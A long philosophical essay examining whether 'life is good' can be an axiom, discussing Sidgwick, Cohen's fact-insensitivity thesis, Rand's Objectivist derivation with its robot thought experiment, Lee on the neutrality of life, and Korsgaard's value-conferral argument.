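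### What is an axiom?

People call a principle an axiom for at least three reasons. One is that they think it is self-evident, meaning that anyone who understands it properly can see that it is true without inferring it from something else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sidgwick and Moore meant no more than this by calling basic moral knowledge intuitive, and Moore denied that such knowledge is infallible. But he thought that nothing could be evidence for such a principle, and he called trying to argue for one a sign of "confusion".

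Other principles count as axioms because nobody can deny them without relying on them. Aristotle defended the principle of non-contradiction by arguing that someone who denies it has to mean one thing by his words and not its opposite. This kind of argument works only if the denial relies on the same claim it denies. Someone who says "nobody is alive" refutes himself by speaking, but someone who says "life is not good" shows only that he is alive, which is consistent with his claim.

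Finally, people sometimes adopt an axiom just to see what follows from it. Euclid assumed in effect that exactly one line through a given point runs parallel to a given line. Nineteenth-century mathematicians replaced this assumption with others and obtained geometries that are just as consistent. Anyone can adopt "life is good" in the same way, but doing so gives no reason to believe it, and a pessimist can adopt the opposite. Calling a value claim an axiom can end an argument only if the claim is self-evident or impossible to deny.

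Sidgwick set four tests for a self-evident axiom in *The Methods of Ethics*:

1. Its terms must be clear and precise.
2. It must still seem self-evident after careful reflection.
3. It must be consistent with the other principles we accept as self-evident.
4. People as competent as ourselves must not deny it.

He required reflection because people mistake strong feelings and opinions they have often heard for insight. He included the last test because when two people contradict each other, at least one is mistaken. If I have no more reason to suspect the other person of error than myself, I should suspend judgement.

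"Life is good" does badly on these tests. It fails the first as it stands, because both "life" and "good" have several meanings. A more precise version is that the life of any conscious being is good for its own sake, whatever it contains, but this is less convincing on reflection. Few people who imagine a life of unbroken agony find it self-evident that such a life has any goodness of its own, and those who still believe it does usually offer a reason, such as the dignity of persons. Sidgwick himself saw nothing desirable in the mere existence of human organisms, even for eternity, unless their consciousness was desirable on the whole. The claim may pass the test of consistency, since a life could be good in itself and still contain enough pain to be bad overall. But Schopenhauer and Benatar, both careful thinkers who knew the subject, deny it.

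"Pain is bad" does better, though not perfectly. Patients with a rare condition called pain asymbolia report that they feel pain but do not mind it, so the claim needs to be restricted to pain that the sufferer minds, and to say only that such pain is bad in itself. Most people find this narrower claim as obvious after reflection as before. It is consistent with the belief that a painful operation is worth having, because something bad in itself can have good effects. It is also consistent with the view that wrongdoers ought to suffer, if the justice of a punishment can outweigh the badness of the pain. The last test is the hardest, because some philosophers reject the claim. The Stoics held that only vice is bad, and Cicero tells how the philosopher Posidonius, lecturing to Pompey during an attack of gout, told his pain that he would never admit it was an evil. Error theorists reject all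 value claims, including this one. But the Stoics had a general theory to defend, and Posidonius did not deny that he was uncomfortable.

### One principle in three worlds

Pain and pleasure need somebody to feel them, so "pain is bad" and "pleasure is good" are principles about living or at least conscious beings, but they may still hold where no such beings exist. Imagine three worlds: one with no life, one whose only conscious inhabitant is a cat basking in the sun, and one whose only conscious inhabitant is an injured cat. Suppose that the basking cat feels no pain, the injured cat feels no pleasure, and pleasure is the only good.

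| | Lifeless world | Basking cat | Injured cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Any pleasure is good" | true | true | true |
| Is there a pleasure there? | no | yes | no |
| "Something is good" | false | true | false |

Logicians read "any pleasure is good" as a claim about everything there is: for any *x*, if *x* is a pleasure, then *x* is good. In symbols this is ∀*x*(*Px* → *Gx*), where *P* stands for being a pleasure and *G* for being good. Only a pleasure that is not good could make it false. The lifeless world contains no pleasures, so the claim is what logicians call vacuously true there, just as "every elephant in this room is asleep" is true of an empty room.

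If a room has no elephants, "every elephant in the room is awake" is vacuously true, and so is "every elephant in the room is asleep". In the same way, "any pleasure is bad" is just as true in the lifeless world as "any pleasure is good". If the principle were true only in this way, we would learn nothing about the lifeless world from it.

Adding "necessarily" strengthens the claim. "Necessarily, any pleasure is good", or □∀*x*(*Px* → *Gx*), means that no possible world contains a pleasure that is not good. The rival principle, "necessarily, any pleasure is bad", is false because of the basking cat. We can also say of the lifeless world that if there had been a pleasure there, it would have been good. This is not vacuous, because it is false that the pleasure would have been bad. Similarly, a lump of sugar in a universe without water is still soluble, because it would dissolve if there were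 water to put it in.

So "something is good" depends on life in a way that "any pleasure is good" does not. James might object that nothing in the lifeless world makes it true that a pleasure there would be good, and that this claim really describes what minds would bring with them. A defender of the principle can agree that the lifeless world contains nothing good, because the principle claims only that a pleasure would be good if there were one. Comparing the three worlds cannot show whether the principle is true because of valuers' attitudes. Anyone who thinks so will want to know whose attitudes count when we describe a world that has none.

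In *Being Realistic About Reasons*, T. M. Scanlon (2014) makes room for both kinds of claim. He argues that there are irreducible truths about what people have reason to do. "You have a reason to help that cat" is a mixed claim, because it depends partly on the ordinary fact that the cat is in pain. The pure claim behind it is that if an animal is in pain, anyone who can help has a reason to do so. This pure claim can be true even if no animals exist. Particular reasons depend on both pure principles and ordinary facts, and the existence of life is one of those facts.

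Many familiar moral principles depend on facts about the world, even if they don't appear to. Väyrynen (2021), in *Against Moral Contingentism*, uses the example of the principle that kicking dogs for fun is wrong. If dogs had shells like armadillos and didn't mind being kicked, it would not be wrong. The basic principle, if there is one, is presumably a more general one about hurting creatures, and the rule about dogs follows from it once we know what dogs are like.

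### Could the basic principles have been different?

Most philosophers assume that pure principles are metaphysically necessary, meaning they hold in every possible world. Rosen (2017), in *Scanlon's modal metaphysics*, argues that Scanlon would do better to call some of them contingent. *The Modal Status of Moral Principles* compares such principles to laws of nature. On this view, there could be an exact duplicate of the basking cat's world in which the cat's pleasure was not good.

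*What is normative necessity* starts from Kit Fine's account of metaphysical necessity, on which a necessary truth is true because of what things essentially are. A triangle must have three sides, for example, because of what it is to be a triangle. But if goodness is a distinct property that the natural sciences cannot describe, as Moore thought, then we can fully explain what pleasure is without mentioning goodness, and what goodness is without mentioning pleasure. Nothing in the nature of either one then guarantees that pleasure is good. Hattiangadi (2018), in *Moral supervenience*, reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that we can conceive of a world with all the same non-moral facts in which suffering is not intrinsically bad, and that whatever is conceivable in this way is possible.

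Rosen calls basic principles normatively necessary, which means that they would have been true however the non-normative facts had turned out. Whether a world contains life is a non-normative fact, so if "any pleasure is good" is normatively necessary, it would still be true if there were no living things. Rosen's odd world, where the cat's pleasure is not good, differs from the other only in its moral laws. Both sides can therefore accept that a basic principle holds whether or not there is life, even though they disagree about whether it could have been false.

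Väyrynen objects that contingent moral principles would lack the authority people expect of morality. Suppose that deontology, which forbids some acts even when they have the best results, is true in our world, and that utilitarianism is true in a world just like ours in every non-moral respect. Then it is wrong in our world to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, but in the other world a man called Wayne, exactly like Väyrynen in every non-moral way, ought to push. Väyrynen asks why each of them should obey the principle that happens to hold where he is. The arguments for and against pushing do not depend on which world the trolley is in, so the difference in what the two men ought to do looks like the outcome of a lottery.

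Hattiangadi replies that nobody worries when laws of nature differ between possible worlds without any deeper explanation. Väyrynen answers that people have to decide whether a moral principle deserves their obedience, but not whether to follow the law of gravity. This is a good answer and counts against Rosen's view, but it isn't decisive. Väyrynen admits that even a necessary moral law might have no further explanation, and learning that the law holds in every possible world would not do much to reassure someone who doubts its authority. *Robust ethical realism, necessary truths and the miracle of morality* (2023) raises a different problem for realists who follow Rosen. These realists regard persons as an especially valuable kind of being. If the principle behind that view could have been false, its truth in a universe that contains persons looks like remarkable luck.

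### Cohen on facts and principles

Scanlon assumes that pure principles lie behind mixed claims. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen offered an argument that anyone who bases a principle on a fact must accept a further principle that does not rest on that fact. Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, sets out the three premises of Cohen's paper "Facts and Principles", published that year. In simplified form they are:

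1. If a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
2. That explanation includes a more basic principle, which someone could go on holding even if they came to deny the fact.
3. The more basic principle may rest on another fact, but the series of explanations cannot go on forever.

Cohen concluded that the series of justifications ends in a principle that rests on no facts. His example starts with the principle that we should keep our promises, because people can pursue their projects safely only if promises are kept. That fact supports keeping promises because we ought to help people pursue their projects. Perhaps we ought to help them because people can be happy only if they pursue their own projects, and we ought to promote people's happiness. If the principle that we ought to promote happiness rests on no further fact, the series ends there.

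Ronzoni and Valentini, in *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*, report Cohen's two reasons for thinking the series must end. The first is that few people believe there are infinitely many principles of the relevant kind. The second is that a person who could never finish giving reasons would not really know why she held her principles. Cohen meant the argument to be neutral about what makes principles true, and about whether any are true. Even an expressivist can accept it, by taking the last principle to express an attitude a person would keep whatever the facts were.

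Suppose someone says that we ought to protect life because nothing could have value without it. Asked why that is a reason to protect life, they will probably answer that we ought to protect whatever value depends on. That principle does not mention life. If value turned out to depend on crystals, we ought to protect crystals under that principle. So "protect life" cannot be this person's basic principle. To make it basic, they would have to drop the reason and hold that we should protect life even if value did not depend on it.

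Loren, a reader of Bertram's post, objected in the voice of an "exuberant evolutionary naturalist" that debates about principles can take place only in a universe where beings of a certain sort have evolved, so every principle rests on that fact. Bertram answered that a basic principle can include a condition, such as that one should act in a certain way if one is in a world where such acts are possible. He added that we would face the same practical problems if a minor god had made us. Another answer is that Cohen was not trying to explain how people come to have principles. Nobody would have thought of the principle that pain is bad if there were no living beings, but the same is true of the law of gravity.

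Pogge distinguishes between a principle's referring to certain facts and its applying only when certain facts hold. "Relieve the pain of any animal you can help" refers to animals and pain, and it requires no action where there are none. Neither feature shows that the existence of animals is a reason for accepting the principle. Cohen's argument concerns only facts that serve as reasons for accepting a principle, so it allows basic principles that are entirely about living beings.

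Any principle could be made basic, though, if it were enough to write its supporting facts into an "if" clause. *How Insensitive* argues that replacing "this fact supports this principle" with "if this fact holds, then so does the principle" is trivial and explains nothing. If the original reasoning was sound, "if value depends on life, protect life" is true whatever the facts, but it only repeats that reasoning. Johannsen, in *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen's Fact-Insensitivity Thesis*, similarly argues that a principle may rest on no facts and still not be fundamental. "Pain felt on a Tuesday is bad" needs no support from the facts, but only because it follows from "pain is bad".

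Several critics think that Cohen's series of explanations does not end where he wanted it to. In Lewis Carroll's story, a tortoise keeps demanding that Achilles add the rule permitting an obvious conclusion as another premise, so they never reach the conclusion. Some of Bertram's readers thought that Cohen had made the tortoise's mistake, because a principle that merely spells out how we already reason from a fact adds no support. Cohen replied that he was asking why a fact justifies a principle, not which premises a valid inference needs. Ypi (2012) argues that the demand for explanation will not stop at principles that are independent of facts, and compares Cohen's difficulty to one that Plato faced about the Forms. Cohen can reply that he asked only why a particular fact supports a particular principle, which is a question that does not arise for a principle that no fact supports. One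 can still ask why that principle is true, but any account of basic principles faces that question.

*Rescuing Political Theory From Fact-Insensitivity* rejects the idea of a series. It describes moral principles as part of a web of beliefs, including beliefs about facts, and calls a principle fundamental when it is deeply embedded in the web. By that standard, a principle could be fundamental and still depend on facts about life. But this changes what "fundamental" means. Cohen wanted to know what justifies what, and a belief may be very hard to give up without justifying the others.

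### A constructivist answer

Cohen's main target was John Rawls, who asked which principles of justice people would choose in an "original position" where they did not know their own place in society. The people choosing know general facts about human beings and institutions, and could not choose without them, so the principles they choose rest on facts. If Cohen is right, these principles cannot be basic. Ronzoni and Valentini accept the form of his argument but question what kind of principle must be basic. Cohen assumed it would be a substantive principle, which tells people directly how to act. Ronzoni and Valentini propose a methodological principle, which tells people how to arrive at substantive ones.

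In simplified form, their series starts with the claim that we ought to act on the principles that a certain procedure delivers, because this procedure is the best way to justify principles without assuming that there are independent moral facts. We ought not to rely on such facts, because nobody has compelling proof that they exist or that they do not. This lack of proof matters because, in any kind of theorising, we ought not to start from assumptions that go beyond what we can plausibly claim to know. The last principle rests on no fact, but it does not require anyone to keep promises or protect life. This version of constructivism is agnostic about whether independent moral facts exist.

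Cohen had already rejected a reply of this kind. Rawls's procedure treats people as free and equal, and Cohen thought this was a substantive moral principle. To show that it need not be one, Ronzoni and Valentini imagine people who must live together but disagree about how. One wants a hierarchy, another wants extra goods for people with ginger hair, and a third believes in equality. None can prove the others wrong. If one proposes that a single person should decide everything, the rest have no reason to agree, because nobody has grounds to think this person knows better. Ronzoni and Valentini conclude that equality is part of the idea of justifying something to people when nobody has special authority, and that imposing one's own view would be irrational as well as immoral.

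This step is the weakest, because the believer in hierarchy might admit that he cannot prove his view and impose it anyway, without claiming any special knowledge. To criticise him, we seem to need the principle that he owes the others a justification they could accept, and that sounds like the kind of moral principle Cohen had in mind. Ronzoni and Valentini concede that they have only sketched how a methodological principle could produce principles for action, and that their approach leaves a good deal open, though they think any plausible version would exclude a rule that permits torturing people for fun. Their reply shows that Cohen's argument alone does not refute constructivism, since he also has to show that method and facts can never be enough.

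If a constructivist theory of this kind succeeds, facts about living agents can help to justify every principle that tells people how to act. Onora O'Neill's version assumes only that these agents are several, have limited rationality and depend on one another. "Protect life" might well be among the principles that such agents could all accept. It would then be a result of the procedure, not an axiom. The most basic principle would be a rule about what to assume when theorising, and that rule does not mention life.

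## If all value needs life, does it follow that life is good?

Some people argue that if nothing could be good without life, then life must be good. James Dean Conroy, an independent writer, defended this inference on a philosophy forum in 2025, and the Russian-born American novelist Ayn Rand published a more elaborate argument in the early 1960s. Their premise is close to what Sidgwick, James and the later Moore believed, although those three would have said "consciousness" or "feeling" instead of "life".

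### Conroy's argument

Conroy posted a long numbered statement in April and a short essay in June. Between them they contain this argument:

1. Only living things can perceive, judge or prefer anything.
2. So without life there would be no value.
3. Anyone who denies that life is good has to be alive to deny it, and so relies on the very thing they reject.
4. Beliefs and ways of living that undermine life die out, so the ones that last treat life as good.
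5. Therefore life is good, and we can judge a policy, a religion or a technology by whether it helps life to flourish.

When a reader asked whose life he meant, Conroy answered that he meant all life and its continuation, not individual lives. Several readers accepted that value needs life. One of them, who posted as Dawnstorm and had a background in sociology, could not see how it followed that life is good. Dawnstorm argued that if value arises only because living things evaluate, then life itself is neutral, and people can evaluate it as they evaluate anything else.

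Conroy replied that by "good" he meant the precondition for goodness to exist. In that sense, "life is good" only repeats that value needs life, and it doesn't help anyone judge a policy. In the ordinary sense of "good", the claim would be informative, but it would need an argument. Another reader, Ourora Aureis, pointed out that the June essay switches between the two senses. Conroy writes there that life "isn't a value" and, a few lines later, that denying the goodness of life is self-defeating.

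### What makes good possible also makes bad possible

The most important objection, from a reader called Tom Storm, is that life is a precondition of disappointment, pain and misery as much as of anything good, so the same reasoning would prove that life is bad. Conroy agreed that nothing could be bad without life, but answered that life must see itself as good to continue. This is a different argument, about survival.

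"Nothing is good unless there is life" does not imply that life is good, or even that anything is good wherever there is life. It means only that life is necessary for anything to be good. Health requires a body, but so does illness, and having a body is not a way of being healthy. Everything good in Pit, the imagined world with more suffering than happiness, also depends on life, yet it would have been better if life had never begun there.

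A weaker conclusion does follow. If friendship is good and only living people can be friends, then life is valuable as a means to friendship. But life is also a means to whatever suffering it contains, so its value as a means varies from one life to another.

In *On Life and Value within Objectivist Ethics*, Touchstone (2018) defends a view like Rand's while granting that life makes negative things possible too. She argues that life makes death possible, but not the reverse. A code of values tells beings how to act, and a being that does nothing soon dies, so she concludes that only life can be the basis of such a code. This shows that a code of values has to be for living beings, but not that it must put living first. Hospice rules, for example, apply only to living patients, but their purpose is to keep patients comfortable, not to make them live longer.

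Some Kantians start from the stronger premise that rational beings give other things their value. Their argument needs separate treatment, because a thing can make value possible without giving value to anything.

### Does the denial refute itself?

Denying that life is good shows only that the speaker is alive. Tom Storm compared the denial to criticising a game while still playing it. Dawnstorm saw some irony in this but no paradox.

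Conroy also argues that nihilists affirm life by eating and breathing, and he asks why antinatalists, who think it wrong or harmful to bring new people into existence, are still alive if death is preferable. As Dawnstorm pointed out, a nihilist may eat only because hunger is unpleasant, which shows a preference for one way of living over another. Antinatalists need not think death is preferable either. Benatar's argument is about starting lives, and a person who wishes never to have been born may still fear dying or have a family to look after.

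Nathaniel Branden, a close associate of Rand, had a stronger version of the argument. *Is Life the Ultimate Value* (Moen 2012) reports it from a reconstruction by the philosopher Douglas Rasmussen. In this version, nobody can value anything without valuing whatever makes that valuing possible. Life makes all valuing possible, so anyone who values anything, even death, implicitly values life.

The first premise seems false. A woman may value kindness only because she grew up with a cruel father, yet she need not value his cruelty. Moen lets the premise stand and objects that the conclusion is too weak for Branden's purpose. Hedonists can value life, even passionately, because nobody can enjoy anything without being alive, and still hold that pleasure is what makes life worth having. Someone who refuses to make life the highest value does not thereby choose death. By that reasoning, a hedonist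 could accuse Rand of choosing pain because she doesn't make pleasure the highest value.

### Survival as evidence of goodness

The claim that life-denying beliefs die out is partly true. A sect that persuades all its members to kill themselves will not last long. But a belief can spread without helping its believers to reproduce. Celibate monastic orders, for example, have lasted for many centuries by recruiting other people's children. Conroy calls antinatalism parasitic, but as Dawnstorm remarked, parasites are often very good at spreading.

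Suppose, though, that selection does eliminate every creature and creed that fails to treat life as good. Natural selection would leave creatures that cling to life whether their lives were good or terrible, so their clinging is poor evidence either way about whether life is good. Similarly, a chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain will outlast one with no threat, but nobody would take its survival as evidence that the threat is real.

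Dawnstorm and another reader, IntrospectionImplosion, also doubted that anyone could use survival as a test. If we call a belief life-affirming because it survived, it is circular to say that it survived because it was life-affirming. Nobody yet knows which beliefs will last, so people making decisions today would need another standard. Conroy replied that people can ask whether life would flourish if everyone acted in a certain way. This test is usable, but it assumes that flourishing is good, which the argument from selection was supposed to support.

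### Rand's derivation

Readers of the forum compared Conroy with Rand, and Conroy objected that she begins with human life and he begins with life in general. There is a more important difference. Conroy says that his axiom needs no proof, whereas Rand tried to derive the value of life from facts about living things. Her main statement is the essay "The Objectivist Ethics", named after Objectivism, her philosophical system. In passages that the Ayn Rand Institute has collected, she defines a value as "that which one acts to gain and/or keep" and asks what sort of being could have one. In outline, her argument runs as follows:

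1. A value is always a value to someone and for some purpose, so values exist only for beings that act for goals.
2. Such a being must face an alternative. If nothing it did could make any difference to it, it would have nothing to gain or lose.
3. The fundamental alternative is existence or non-existence, and only living things face it, because they die unless they keep acting in the right ways.
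4. So only living things can have values.
5. Values that serve as means must lead to some ultimate goal, or none of them would have a point.
6. The actions that keep an organism going all serve its life, and its life does not serve any further goal.
7. So the ultimate value for each living thing is its own life.

Rand thought that value's dependence on life closed the gap between facts and values. She wrote that "the fact that a living entity *is*, determines what it *ought* to do." Because people, unlike other animals, can act against their own survival, she added that ethics applies to a person who has chosen to live.

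Rand's account also gave her a reply to Moore. As Moen explains it, she thought that "value" gets its meaning from cases in which a living thing can gain or lose something, so calling Moore's beautiful but uninhabited world valuable would be like talking about libraries without books. But people can learn a concept in one setting and apply it correctly in another. Children learn what "hot" means from what they touch, yet stars were hot before any living thing could feel heat. Rand would need to show that the concept of value applies only where a living thing can gain or lose something, not just that people learn it from such cases.

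Huemer, in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, reconstructs Rand's argument in thirteen steps and finds eight flaws in it. Some concern her claims about alternatives. If you were certain to receive a million dollars tomorrow whatever you did, the money would still be worth having. A storm cloud has to keep absorbing water vapour or it will disperse, but it would be absurd to infer that survival is good for the cloud. Defenders of Rand can answer that an organism, such as Rolston's tree, repairs itself in ways that a cloud does not. The cloud may therefore not be a fair comparison, but they still have to explain why an organism's activity would show that its life is good.

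Inferring that life is good is the weakest step in Rand's argument. "Value" can mean what someone values or what is actually valuable. An alcoholic acts to get another drink, so by Rand's definition the drink is a value for him, but it may be very bad for him. "Goal" is ambiguous too, because Rand explained in a footnote that an organism's automatic functions are goal-directed only in the sense that they result in its survival. Huemer replies that in this sense a cloud has the goal of making the ground muddy. Without these two words, the argument is that organisms act to sustain their lives and therefore their lives are good, which does not follow.

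He adds that if evolution has given organisms any ultimate goal, it is to copy their genes, not to stay alive. And even if each life were good for the creature living it, Rand's conclusion that people should promote only their own lives would not follow. An altruist could accept that life is what is good for people and promote everyone's life.

### Robots that can and cannot care

Rand supported her claim by imagining an immortal, indestructible robot that moves and acts but that nothing can affect or change. She thought such a robot could have no values because it would have nothing to gain or lose.

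Robert Nozick discussed the example in his 1971 article "On the Randian Argument". He asked whether someone could program a machine to value states of affairs that do not affect it, according to *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (Conjectures and Refutations, 2015). If so, the machine would have values even though it had nothing to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Rand, as quoted by the blog Check Your Premises, credits him with also objecting that the example begs the question by assuming that nonliving things cannot be harmed. Real robots can break down through their own failures, which the entry takes as a reason to say that they can have values too.

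That last point concedes too much to Rand, since it accepts that what matters is being easy to break. Her robot differs from us in at least two ways. It cannot die, and nothing it does can please or hurt it. Moen varies these features one at a time. One of his robots can be destroyed and can act to prevent this, but it feels nothing. The other cannot be destroyed, but it has a full range of human emotions and will be very sad if its house burns down.

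| | Can it be destroyed? | Can it feel or care? | Can it have values, on Moen's view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand's robot | no | no | no |
| Moen's unfeeling robot | yes | no | no |
| Moen's feeling robot | no | yes | yes |
| An ordinary person | yes | yes | yes |

The answers in the last column match those about feeling and caring, not those about destruction. Huemer makes the same point with an immortal robot that loves several people, is passionate about classical music and holds strong views about socialism. It is hard to believe that nothing could matter to this robot just because it will never die.

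A follower of Rand could reply that feelings exist to keep organisms alive, so an indestructible being would have no use for them. Moen answers that a useless feeling is still possible, and he compares the being to a patient who can buy an anaesthetic for $5 before an operation. Without it she will be in agony, but the nurses will strap her down, the surgeon will wear earplugs, and she will recover equally well. She obviously has a reason to buy the anaesthetic, even though it makes no difference to her survival.

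Conroy could say that a robot with feelings would count as alive. But then "life" would mean the capacity to care about things, and bacteria, which he includes, might not qualify. Moen faces a smaller difficulty, because he also endorses Rand's claim that values exist only in relation to living agents, and his own robot appears to be a counterexample unless it counts as living. Even if value requires caring, it doesn't follow that caring is good, since a being that can care about things can also suffer when it loses them.

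### Survival or a good life?

Douglas Den Uyl and Douglas Rasmussen answered Nozick in 1978, and in *In Defense of Natural End Ethics* (1983) they described their position as a "natural end" interpretation and defence of Rand. They argued that life is an end in itself for every living thing, but that each living thing lives as a particular kind of thing, such as an oak or a rabbit. The ultimate end of a human being is therefore to live as a human being, which means living well and not merely surviving. In Cato Unbound's *Neither Stoicist Nor Putnam-Wittgensteinian* (2010), Rasmussen called this a "life-based approach to natural teleology", teleology being the study of ends or purposes. In *More Different Than You Think* (2024), Den Uyl and Rasmussen distinguish Rand's ethics from their own, which they call Individualistic Perfectionism.

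Their reading explains how death can sometimes be better than a degraded existence, as Rasmussen accepts. This would be puzzling if mere survival were the highest value. Their reading also avoids a problem in Rand's theory. If morality applies only to people who have chosen to live, a suicidal terrorist who has not chosen to live seems to have no obligations. Moen quotes Rasmussen's answer that life is a value "because of what it is", whether or not anyone chooses it.

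Rand's argument changes the meaning of "life". It begins from the alternative of existence or non-existence, and a miserable or dishonest person exists as much as anyone else. Huemer objects that if the conclusion concerns only the life proper to a human being, the argument has not established it. Moen adds that "proper" is a value word. If all values come from life, we need to know what makes one human life more proper than another, and biology alone is not enough to settle this. It may show what a human body tends to do, but what our bodies prompt us to do is not always right.

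Ho (2017), in *Survival is the Ultimate End*, also rejects the idea that a creature's kind determines its end, but does so to argue that the end is survival. If a rabbit grew wings that helped her find food, the wings would be good for her, although rabbits are not supposed to have wings. Ho then imagines a single organism without feelings that comes into existence in an otherwise empty universe. It belongs to no species and has no ecosystem or fellow creatures to serve, yet it still seems to have the end of staying alive. Because it would have this end in any surroundings, Ho concludes that survival is the only ultimate end of any living thing. Ho uses "survival" to mean the whole process by which an organism sustains itself, including what other philosophers call flourishing.

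The example does not clearly exclude reproduction. A bacterium could divide without a mate, and it needs nutrients to survive as well as to divide. Ho also assumes that living things have ends they ought to realise. Someone who doubts this will say that the lone organism keeps itself going for a while and then stops, and that neither outcome is good or bad. The argument may show what an organism's end would be if it had one, but not that it has one.

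Human choices count against the view that survival is the only ultimate value. Moen imagines a prisoner whose execution begins tomorrow, either by lethal injection, which takes ten minutes, or by crucifixion, which takes two days. Crucifixion gives the longer life, but nobody would recommend it. Moen also imagines a patient who has two years to live, almost entirely free of pain. A drug would add two or three months but would cost three-quarters of his salary and make him constantly nauseous, and he might reasonably refuse it. Moen concludes that happiness is the ultimate purpose and that we should choose to live only if we can expect more happiness than unhappiness.

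Moen thinks Rand may have agreed, since she wrote that happiness can be the "purpose" of ethics but that life is its "standard". On this reading, people should guide their actions by what sustains their lives because that is the best way to become happy. Whether it is the best way is a question for psychology. If Moen is right, the reason to pursue life is happiness, which is part of life. Touchstone reports a related objection from the philosopher J. Charles King, who argued that a person who chooses to live in order to pursue other values treats life as a means. She considers replying that these choices add up to choosing one's whole life as the ultimate value, but she sees a problem, because people who decide from moment to moment often live quite differently from those who plan ahead.

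Moen's cases do not show that life has no value of its own. A person who valued both survival and freedom from pain could also choose the injection, because two more days of life are not worth two days of agony.

### Is life itself worth anything?

Thomas Nagel thought that life has some value of its own. He wrote that if we set aside everything that makes experience better or worse, what remains is "emphatically positive", so a life can be worth living even when the bad things in it outweigh the good. Lee, in *The Neutrality of Life*, argues against this by asking how life's own value would depend on its length. He thinks each of the likely answers makes either a very long empty life too good or a very short painful life worth living.

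Suppose that life itself is worth 1 point a year. Someone who lives for 73 years, roughly the world's life expectancy in 2020, with pleasures, friendships and achievements worth another 10 points a year, has a life worth 73 + 730 = 803 points. Now imagine an empty life, with no pleasure, pain, desires, knowledge or friends, only the experience of a uniform grey. If it lasts 804 years, it is worth 804 points, which makes it better than the excellent human life, and that is very hard to believe.

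A defender of Nagel could say instead that life adds a fixed amount of value however long it lasts. A mildly bad life might have contents worth −1 point a year for 73 years. If that life is worth living, as Nagel's view suggests, life itself must add more than 73 points. If it adds 74, the total is +1. But a life that lasts one minute would also receive 74 points, so it would be worth living even if that minute contained 73 points of suffering, at more than 38 million times the intensity of the mildly bad life.

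Lee's third option is that the value of life itself rises with its length but levels off. He uses the formula *ct*/(*t* + *n*), where *t* is the length of the life in years, *c* is the most that life itself can ever add, and *n* is the number of years it takes to add half of that. In the table, life itself still adds 74 points over 73 years, so that the mildly bad life is still just worth living. The good life has contents worth +1 point a year, so its total value is 73 + 74 = 147 points.

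| Years to reach half the maximum (*n*) | Endless empty life | Good life of 73 years | Suffering that a one-year life can contain and still break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 147 | 37.5 |
| 20 | 94 | 147 | 4.5 |
| 73 | 148 | 147 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1,088 | 147 | 1.1 |

If *n* is high, an endless, empty life is better than a good human life, and if *n* is low, a year of terrible suffering is worth living. When *n* is 73, both problems occur. The empty life is slightly better than the good one, and a year almost twice as miserable as an average year of the mildly bad life is worth living.

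This is a strong argument against the first two options but a weaker one against the third. With *n* at 20, the empty life is clearly worse than the good one, but a year with a little under 4.5 points of suffering still counts as worth living. People who already think that 73 years of mild misery are worth living may accept that. They must also accept that an endlessly grey life is worth almost two-thirds as much as a good one, which seems far too high.

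One could avoid both results by saying that life itself adds value only in proportion to the good things in it, so that empty lives and lives of pure suffering gain nothing. Lee replies that it would then be simpler to attribute the added value to the good things themselves. Another proposal is that the value of life is too slight to outweigh even the pain of a pinprick. But then no life with more bad than good in it would be worth living, and the main reason for believing that life itself is good was to allow that some such lives are.

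Lee's argument is about what makes a life good for the one who lives it. Conroy was talking about life as a whole, and someone might hold that a universe is better for containing living things even if their lives do them no good. The comet that sterilises a planet of bacteria tests that view better. If bacteria cannot fare well or badly, Lee's argument does not apply to them, so a person could accept all of it and still think the comet had destroyed something good.

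## Must whatever gives other things value be valuable itself?

Conroy and Rand argued that life must exist before anything can be good. Many followers of Kant start from a stronger claim, that rational beings give other things their value by choosing them. This can seem to imply that rational beings are valuable themselves, because it seems odd that something worthless could make other things worth having.

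Korsgaard gave the best-known version of this argument in a 1986 paper on Kant's Formula of Humanity, the command to treat every human being never merely as a means but always also as an end. Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, restates it and revises it in reply to critics. In outline, the original argument runs as follows:

1. A rational being cannot decide to pursue an end without taking it to be good.
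2. Most of our ends are simply things we want, and such things are not good in themselves.
3. So we must think that they are good because we rationally choose them.
4. The power of rational choice, which Kant calls "humanity", is therefore the condition of all other value, and its own value has no further condition.
5. So we must value that power, in other people as well as in ourselves.

Suppose Nadia decides to learn the cello, and we ask what makes this worth doing. She wants to, but people want many things that are not worth having. She expects it to make her happy, but Kant thought that even happiness is good only on a condition. We keep asking what makes each thing good until we reach Nadia's capacity to choose her ends by reason, where the regress is supposed to stop. Ridge's *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?* quotes Korsgaard's conclusion that rational nature "must itself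 be something of unconditional value".

Timmermann (2006), in *Value without regress*, denies that Kant argued this way. On his reading, Kant was only surveying candidates for an end that everyone must respect, and did not think that conferring value is what makes a person special. The argument could be sound even if Kant never made it.

### Does choosing make things good?

Langton, in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, finds a gap at almost every step of the argument. The first is between thinking it reasonable to pursue an end and thinking that the end is good. Someone may think it reasonable to spend an evening on a crossword without thinking that a finished crossword is good. This gap is small, because a Kantian can reply that the solver thinks the enjoyment is good. The gap between thinking that an end is good and thinking that one has made it good is larger.

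Langton tests this step with a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*: do the gods love a thing because it is good, or is it good because they love it? She compares a jury, which can wrongly find someone guilty, with a judge, who makes the sentence twenty years by saying so. Korsgaard's argument requires Nadia to be like the judge.

Choosing usually seems more like the jury's task. Before Nadia chose the cello, she compared it with the piano and thought about the sound, the cost and the music she could play. If her choice was going to make either instrument worth learning, it is hard to see what she was trying to get right. Followers of Moore therefore think that good choices respond to value already there. Donald Regan, who defends Moore's view of goodness in *How to Be a Moorean* (2003), reports that he looks for some deep worth in himself that would explain why anything that happens to him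 matters, and does not find it. He still thinks that much of what goes on in his life has intrinsic value, both good and bad. If he is right, the questions about the cello can stop at the playing and the music, without going on to the player.

Step 2 does not rule out this possibility. Even if wanting something does not make it good, it doesn't follow that choosing it does. A thing's value can also depend on a condition that isn't the source of that value. Langton distinguishes three ways in which the value of happiness might depend on a good will: happiness might help a good person to do her duty, she might deserve it, or she might make it good by choosing it. The good will confers the value only in the third case, and Langton thinks Kant's main reason for making the value of happiness depend on a good will was that good people deserve to be happy.

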